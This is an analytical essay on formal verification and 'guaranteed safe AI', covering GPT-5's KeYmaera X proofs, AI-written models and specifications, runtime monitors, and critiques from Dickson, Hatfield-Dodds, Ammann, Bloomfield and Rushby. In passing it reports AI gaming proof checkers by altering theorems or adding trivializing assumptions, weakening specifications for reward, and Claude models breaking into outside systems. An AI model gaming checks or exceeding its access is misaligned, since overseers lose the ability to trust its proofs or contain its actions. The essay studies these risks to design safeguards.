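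Kabra and colleagues chose five problems that KeYmaera X's existing automation could not solve. They gave GPT-5 up to eight attempts and a total budget of $24 for each problem, and it proved all five. When they gave it a full list of its previous attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two.

| Problem | Proved with full list | Proved with summaries | Cost with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey populations | No | Yes | $15.60 |
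| Train with air brakes | No | Yes | $12.20 |
| Nuclear plant coolant | No | Yes | $12.70 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | Yes | Yes | $8.80 |
| Temperature of a chemical reaction | Yes | Yes | $5.70 |

A human expert took three days to prove the coolant problem. GPT-5's first batch of four parallel attempts produced a proof in 47 minutes for $6.90.

The predator–prey problem shows what kind of idea GPT-5 had to find. A forest department must keep both populations above a minimum forever. It can add animals from time to time, but does not know how long it will have to wait before the next opportunity. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the equations are

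x' = ax − bxy

y' = dxy − gy

Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. For example, if a = 0.6, b = 0.03, d = 0.005 and g = 0.5, this happens at 100 prey and 20 predators. If the forest has 80 prey and 15 predators, the department can add 20 prey and 5 predators, and the populations then stay constant indefinitely. GPT-5 turned this strategy into a 49-line proof that covers unlimited time and all suitable values of the four constants. A related problem in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition covered only 3.64 units of time.

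Kabra and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to find safe rules for the controller, given the system model and an informal description of the desired strategy. GPT-5 solved four of the five problems, while an earlier tool solved none. Each problem had a $10 budget, which ran out on the coolant system.

Five problems are too few to support a general success rate, and the team includes two of KeYmaera X's developers, who know which problems suit the tool. Still, the result is relevant to the shortage of experts that limited theorem proving. The problems involved nonlinear equations and unbounded time, and the proofs cost less than an hour of an engineer's work.

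Better search does not reduce some difficulties. The error in a flowpipe depends on the equations and the algorithm. If the distance between neighbouring states of a system doubles every second, a 1-millimetre error added by the tool grows to about a metre in ten seconds, whether a person or an AI chose the settings.

AI could still help by choosing the settings that developers of tools like CORA now work out by hand. It could also look for a symbolic proof and avoid the flowpipe, as GPT-5 did with the populations. But such a proof requires a suitable invariant or barrier certificate, and some safe systems may have none simple enough to check.

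### Checking proofs and keeping them valid

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proof scripts is one of the best uses of language models because mistakes do no harm. If the AI writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. Tegmark and Omohundro relied on the same safeguard when they proposed accepting proofs from an untrusted AI.

The argument is sound as long as the checker works and the AI has proved the right theorem. An AI can get a file past the checker by changing the theorem or adding an assumption that makes it trivial. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) warns that newcomers to the Lean proof assistant may not know about these pitfalls, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory. Two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, then check that the AI's proofs establish exactly those statements. Falda's system also makes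 the checkers list every assumption that a proof depends on. But it often uses a theorem in one formal language to justify a claim in another, and a person still has to vouch that the two mean the same thing.

Proof checkers can have bugs. Some steps in GPT-5's population proof only work around a bug in KeYmaera X that blocks valid reasoning. That kind of bug only wastes time, but one that accepts invalid reasoning is more dangerous when an AI makes thousands of attempts, because the AI might stumble on it and exploit it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people now consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs.

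AI search could make proofs much easier to maintain. If the owner of the thermostat installs a stronger heater, they can have an AI search for a new proof instead of asking an expert to repair the old one. Falda's build system rechecks the proofs whenever a programmer changes the code. Kabra and colleagues told GPT-5 to write out its proof steps instead of leaving them to KeYmaera X's automation, so that later changes to the automation would be less likely to break the proof.

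None of this detects a change that nobody records. If the thermostat's relay slows down with age, the code and the proof stay the same, and only a measurement can show that the proof no longer applies, so Mitsch and Platzer's runtime monitors are still necessary.

### Writing the model

A program is already a mathematical object, but somebody has to create the mathematical model of a physical system. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this from a written description. They asked three OpenAI models to express 20 hard undergraduate physics problems about motion in the language of KeYmaera X. Each language model had five tries per problem, with up to three rounds of syntax corrections in each try.

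With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o succeeded on 20% of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45% and o3 on 70%. All three models are old now, so current ones may well do better. On the six problems that none of them solved, o3 gave answers that could be right but were too complicated for the automatic check.

One of the problems shows how subtle the mistakes can be. A point covers half of a distance at speed v₀, then travels at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. The task is to find its average speed, which is 30 km/h if the three speeds are 20, 40 and 80 km/h. Kabra and colleagues present a plausible model of this problem in which any answer counts as correct. The model doesn't require the point to move, so each stage can last zero seconds, and every average speed fits a distance of zero covered in zero time. The automatic check caught this mistake by comparing the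 model with the textbook solution.

There is no textbook solution for a new engine, and a language model asked to describe a real system can reproduce a textbook example instead. In a case described in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), researchers behind a benchmark called SysMoBench asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database built on the Raft consensus protocol. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

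Tolmach and Klaus therefore prefer to translate programs with fixed rules, ideally ones that somebody has proved correct. Correcting a mistake in a rule fixes every translation that uses the rule. Fixed rules would suit the parts of Toyota's Simulink diagrams whose meaning is clear. An AI might help write the rules, but if a supplier has hidden a component's equations in a black box, the AI can only guess them from the component's behaviour.

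An easier safeguard is to run the model and the original on the same inputs and compare the results. Kabra and colleagues point out that this also works for physical systems, since engineers can compare a model's predictions with measurements from test runs. But by the same calculation as for Toyota's engine, they would need about 6.9 million independent steps without a mismatch to support a claim of at most one error per million steps. At one step per second, that would take 80 days of continuous operation, in conditions representative of the machine's later use. Several machines could share the work, and an AI could plan the tests and analyse the data, but engineers would still have to take the measurements.

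### Writing the specification

AI can also write specifications, and some are useful. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that specifications written by language models caught one in eight of the hundreds of bugs in a collection from real Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. Kabra and colleagues report that researchers have also used language models to write specifications for the components of cyber-physical systems.

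The danger is a specification that is easy to prove but wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers asked an AI system to formalize a deliberately false statement, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The AI's version added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false statement becomes provable. Mitsch's controller that sets the speed to 1,000 was provably safe because of a similarly convenient assumption.

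A mistake like this can look harmless in a physical specification. Suppose an AI writes that "whenever the heater switches off, the temperature is between 18 and 22 degrees". A controller that never switches the heater off satisfies this, even as the room warms towards 50 degrees. An AI rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to write such a specification, because weakening the claim is easier than fixing the controller.

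Estimates of how often AI gets specifications wrong vary widely. A ScienceToStartup summary reports that Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems in one test of program verification, though a stricter automatic comparison accepted only 81.3%. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Neither test involved physical systems.

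### Auditing what the AI wrote

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because nobody else knows what the user wants. But software can catch many wrong specifications by testing them on examples. A good specification accepts every example of correct behaviour and rejects the same examples when their results are changed to wrong ones.

GPT-4 once wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it accepts an empty result whatever the lists contain. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. An automatic test can expose the gap by replacing that result with a wrong one and checking whether the specification accepts it.

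The same test could work for the thermostat. An engineer would supply a recording in which the temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees, and a program would alter it so that the heater stays on and the room reaches 30. The faulty specification above accepts both recordings, which shows that it is too weak. The alterations need to resemble real failures, which is harder to achieve for a car in traffic than for a list of numbers.

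Another method is to ask the user directly. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, looks for inputs on which different AI-written programs give different results, then asks the user which result is right. If the task is to find the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it might ask whether the answer should be [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" makes clear that repeats should not count. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of the AI-written code without the tool and 84% with it. The tasks were small programming problems, and Lahiri lists real systems as an open challenge.

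Using a second AI as the judge is less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus report that AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, a verification tool. People may not be able to catch what the AI judges miss. Keles argues that readers used to trust verified software partly because experts had staked their reputations on it and others had spent years examining it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than the same experts could review.

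## Does the record of hybrid systems count against guaranteed safe AI?

AI has made proofs much cheaper to find, but somebody still has to supply an accurate model and the right specification. Sceptics about guaranteed safe AI think this is where it will fail, and the history of hybrid systems seems to support them. Their argument has four steps:

1. A proof shows that a machine is safe only if the machine matches its model.
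2. Even for car engines, engineers rarely had a model that was both accurate and simple enough for a proof.
3. An AI system that acts among people and other computers is harder to model than an engine.
4. Strong safety guarantees for such AI systems are therefore unlikely soon.

### The published critiques

Andrew Dickson's long 2024 critique comes close to this version and relies on evidence from cyber-physical systems. One example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

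Dickson also notes that self-driving cars come with no proof that they will not crash, despite heavy investment and the danger to life. Dickson concludes that formal methods can at best guarantee the behaviour of rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Toyota's engine would have been better evidence than the Mars lander, because researchers tried to prove properties of the engine's physical behaviour and got stuck.

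Dickson goes slightly too far in claiming that no engineered system has a guarantee about its physical behaviour, because the proofs for train controllers and ACAS X do include motion. But those proofs cover only a controller or a set of advisories under stated assumptions, and nobody has proved a complete train or aircraft safe.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, uses no evidence from cyber-physical systems. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and supports formal verification as one method among several. The talk gives other reasons for doubt:

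- Language models are far too large to verify. Even a small one has a few billion parameters.
- A proof that relies on a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality.
- Verified software written by AI is useful, but people will still choose general-purpose AI wherever it works better, and that AI has to be safe too.

In reply to both critics, Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, largely agrees that large networks are intractable to verify. But Ammann says guaranteed safe AI does not require verifying them, because a gatekeeper checks what the AI proposes to do. The thermostat supports this reply, since its checker needed only the room's equations, regardless of which language model chose when to heat. A serious objection to a gatekeeper would therefore concern the accuracy of its world model rather than the size of the network.

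### Can a monitor detect a wrong model?

Nobody in this debate denies that a proof depends on its model. To deal with this, Ammann recommends a monitor and backup controller, as do Dalrymple and colleagues. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but objects that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but not to the design. Mitsch and Platzer also combined proofs with monitors, because a proof shows what happens if the model is right and a monitor checks whether it is.

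A monitor needs accurate information and a safe action to take. The F-16's ground-collision system has both, in the form of a terrain map and an automatic pull-up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why other machines are less fortunate. They compare an AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a permitted area with a self-driving car:

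- The drone's monitor can get its position from a conventional navigation system and steer back with conventional guidance. Engineers can assure both parts with established methods.
- The car's monitor has to know where the pedestrians and other vehicles are, which usually takes machine learning. If the monitor and the main controller both fail to recognise a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a fatal manoeuvre.

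Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) states the general problem that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by a learned perception system. A simpler monitor, such as automatic emergency braking, avoids some of this difficulty but misses many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at intersections.

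Engineers can also be wrong about something the monitor never checks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet.

Even a monitor that detects the problem may do so too late. A car can brake when its model fails, but an AI agent cannot take back an email or a shipment of DNA, so the model has to be right before the agent takes an irreversible action.

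Dickson also points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could establish that a computer is running the verified program. Physical machines would also need inspections, because these methods could not show whether a thermostat's relay is still as fast as it was last year.

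### Deliberately pessimistic models

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, replied to Dickson that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life. Even if this is true, it helps less than it seems to, because look-up tables, delays and hidden equations held up the work on Toyota's engine, not unknown laws of physics. Exact equations can also be hard to use, as Robertson's chemical reaction showed.

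Ammann's better reply is that a world model can be deliberately pessimistic rather than precise, like the over-approximations in reachability analysis. If the specification is that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, the model only has to include everything that might push the temperature up, not predict the actual temperature.

This worked in the train proofs, where overestimating the stopping distance only made trains brake somewhat early. But a pessimistic standard can rule out useful behaviour, as the ACAS X designers' objection to the first proved regions shows.

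Worst-case assumptions become much more restrictive when a model includes people. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared is about to pass someone standing 1 metre from its path. If the model allows that person to run into the road at 3 metres per second, they could be in the car's path within a third of a second. To be sure of stopping by then, the car could go no faster than about 6 kilometres per hour, even if it reacted instantly. Drivers go faster because people on the pavement hardly ever run into the road. A model could include that fact as a probability, but then the guarantee would be only as good as the estimate of how people behave.

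Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that the simplification has no certified limit on its error. The robot's success is evidence that a simple model can be useful, which Toyota's engineers already knew from their own simulations, but not that a sound one is available.

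### Proving only narrow things

Ammann accepts much of the claim that AI's surroundings are harder to model. Ammann does not recommend guaranteed safe AI for problems that depend on what particular people do, or for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Better candidates include power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well. Each application would be narrow, but Ammann expects that many of them together could cover a lot of useful work.

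DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds likewise says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

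Omohundro answers that a biosafety board could decide which sequences are safe, and the synthesiser would then need only a proof that it makes no others. That proof would not require a model of the human body. But this approach does not work for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed software for designing provably safe molecules, because new molecules would not be on any list of safe ones.

Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect people. This test would need a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. But it would block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells, and it covers only infection, so a sequence for making a toxin would need a separate test.

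Software is the most favourable case for narrow proofs, as DARPA's helicopter showed, but users can easily overestimate what a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. The two companies disagree about what counts as verified code, but someone who installs a library runs all of it, and a flaw outside the proved part can do as much damage as one inside.

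Proving that a program can withstand attacks is also much easier than proving that it will never harm another computer. The first proof requires a model of the program and of what an attacker can send to it, while the second would require a model of every computer the program can reach, including faults that nobody has discovered. An ordinary database query might trigger one of those faults. An AI agent with unrestricted access to the internet would need the second kind of proof.

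Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody will have proved that a mechanical lock design can't be picked and built at least three copies of it. The example is narrow, since a lock contains no software, interacts only with the person trying to open it, and can have any shape the designer likes. Even so, the proof needs a definition of "picking" that includes tools nobody has invented yet.

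### Is an unproven system probably unsafe?

Omohundro's most ambitious reply is that a complex system with no proof of safety is very likely unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. On this view, the difficulty of proving things about engines is a reason to redesign engines rather than an argument against guaranteed safe AI.

Omohundro supports this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which he says guarantees a proof of any safety property a system really has. The theorem guarantees a proof only of what follows logically from a given set of axioms, and the axioms may not settle every question. Asarin and Maler's work on systems with three variables shows why. If every safe system of this kind had a proof in some reliable proof system, an algorithm could decide reachability by simulating a system while searching through all possible proofs, because it would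 eventually either reach the unsafe state or find a proof of safety. No algorithm can decide reachability for these systems, so some safe ones have no proof. These systems are contrived, and Omohundro reasonably replies that engineers should design systems they can verify. Still, the lack of a proof does not by itself show that a system is unsafe.

Aircraft software has an excellent record with very little formal proof, which is practical evidence against the claim. The claim is much stronger where someone is looking for weaknesses, as DARPA's hackers were. A hostile AI might search a computer for weaknesses in the same way, whereas the gusts of wind an autopilot must handle are not chosen to defeat it.

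### Would higher stakes pay for better models?

Omohundro also argues that past adoption is a poor guide to future adoption because the need for proofs and the technology for producing them are both changing quickly. A government might pay far more for proofs that help prevent a catastrophe, even though a carmaker may refuse to spend years verifying one engine controller.

Money or legal pressure would probably remove some of Toyota's obstacles. A regulator could force suppliers to disclose their equations, and a large team could write formal requirements. But extra money helps most when engineers already know how to build the model. Aviation has high stakes, strict regulators and large budgets, and its proofs still cover only software or simplified encounters. Further work on ACAS X produced a better model of the intruder aircraft but no proof of the whole system.

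Dickson expected AI to improve theorem proving, but thought it would not help much with models and specifications until it was superhuman. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) describes a more hopeful scenario, in which an AI model for writing verified software spreads widely in 2025 and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. Claude's 2026 proofs for software libraries came later than in this scenario and are much narrower, but they make the effort past proofs required a weak argument for Dickson's side. The evidence so far on models favours Dickson, since AI-written models of real software have matched the code only about half the time.

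### What critical-systems engineers recommend

Bloomfield and Rushby have spent decades working on assurance for critical systems, which means justifying the belief that a system will fail very rarely. They call guaranteed safe AI "speculative", but they also reject the main alternative, training and testing a model until it seems trustworthy.

They want failure rates too low for testing to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest about one failure in a billion for fatal accidents, and perhaps one in a trillion for risks to humanity's existence. By the same calculation as for Toyota's engine, establishing a rate of one in a billion would take about 6.9 billion trials without a failure, or more than 200 years at one trial per second.

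Fixing every fault that turns up may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from Koopman that compares two systems, each of which fails about once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second, so fixing the faults they had seen would make the second system hardly any safer. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the serious failures of language models to follow the second system's pattern.

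Part of Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to guaranteed safe AI is that it leaves out the hardest work. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps and find only three of them in the proposal. The table applies the steps to a thermostat in a room where a clinic stores medicine.

| Step | Thermostat example | In guaranteed safe AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the surroundings | The room, the weather, and how the sensor can fail | Yes |
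| State what the system should do | Keep the room near 20 degrees | No |
| Look for hazards | A jammed relay could leave the heater on | No |
| Write safety requirements | Stay between 18 and 22 degrees | Yes |
| Check the requirements against the hazards | Find out whether the medicine spoils below 22 degrees | No |
| Specify how the system works | Heater on at 19 degrees, off at 20.5 | No |
| Verify the design and the code | Prove that the temperature stays within the limits | Yes |
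| Make the overall case for safety | Explain why the model, limits and proof are good enough | No |

They accept that some of the missing steps may be implicit. But they consider finding hazards, checking the requirements and making the overall case the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong.

The document that sets out the overall argument is called a safety case or assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and says that engineers maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system. A proof could be part of the evidence, alongside tests, inspections and reasons for trusting the model.

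*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends building systems that use AI safely instead of trying to make AI models safe. It calls for external monitors, backup components that work differently from the main ones, and designs that fail safely. This resembles the gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, and the two groups disagree more about how strong a guarantee such a design can provide than about the design itself. Bloomfield and Rushby also thought that language models were approaching their limits, which looks mistaken now that AI has formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. But their case for external checks does not depend on that forecast, and more capable AI arguably makes it stronger.

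### How good is the analogy?

One difference that makes AI harder to verify than an engine is that an AI planner searches through options and can favor those its world model gets wrong, while an engine does no such search. Suppose a planner compares a million plans, and its world model wrongly rates one harmful plan as both safe and the best available. A planner that chose at random would pick this plan one time in a million, but one that chooses the best-rated plan will pick it every time. An error rate measured in ordinary operation, such as the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, could therefore badly understate the risk.

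A general-purpose AI also has no fixed job. Toyota's engineers knew that their controller would run an engine, but the developer of a language model does not know whether customers will use it to write poems or manage a chemical plant, so even listing the hazards is hard. An engine's specification, though laborious to write, concerns quantities that engineers can measure, whereas they have no comparable way to measure whether advice is harmful.

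Other differences make AI easier to verify. Much of what AI does is digital, and a model of a computer can be nearly exact, so a proof about a program that only processes files avoids the errors that accumulate in a flowpipe. Verification can often take longer, too. The owner of a new firewall can wait for the proof before installing it and keep the old one if the proof fails, whereas a car on a motorway cannot safely do nothing.

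Designers can also change the task to make the system easier to prove safe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving shuttle bus, which needs AI to recognise other road users on a public road but not on its own fenced track. An AI developer could similarly let an agent choose from a short list of permitted actions instead of giving it full use of a computer. The agent would then be less useful, and a competitor might not accept the same restriction.

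The analogy with hybrid systems is closest for AI that controls physical equipment, which has all the old modelling problems and some new ones. For software written by AI, seL4 and DARPA's helicopter are better precedents, and much more encouraging. AI that persuades, advises or negotiates with people has no good precedent in either field, and verifying it is probably harder than the example of Toyota's engine suggests.
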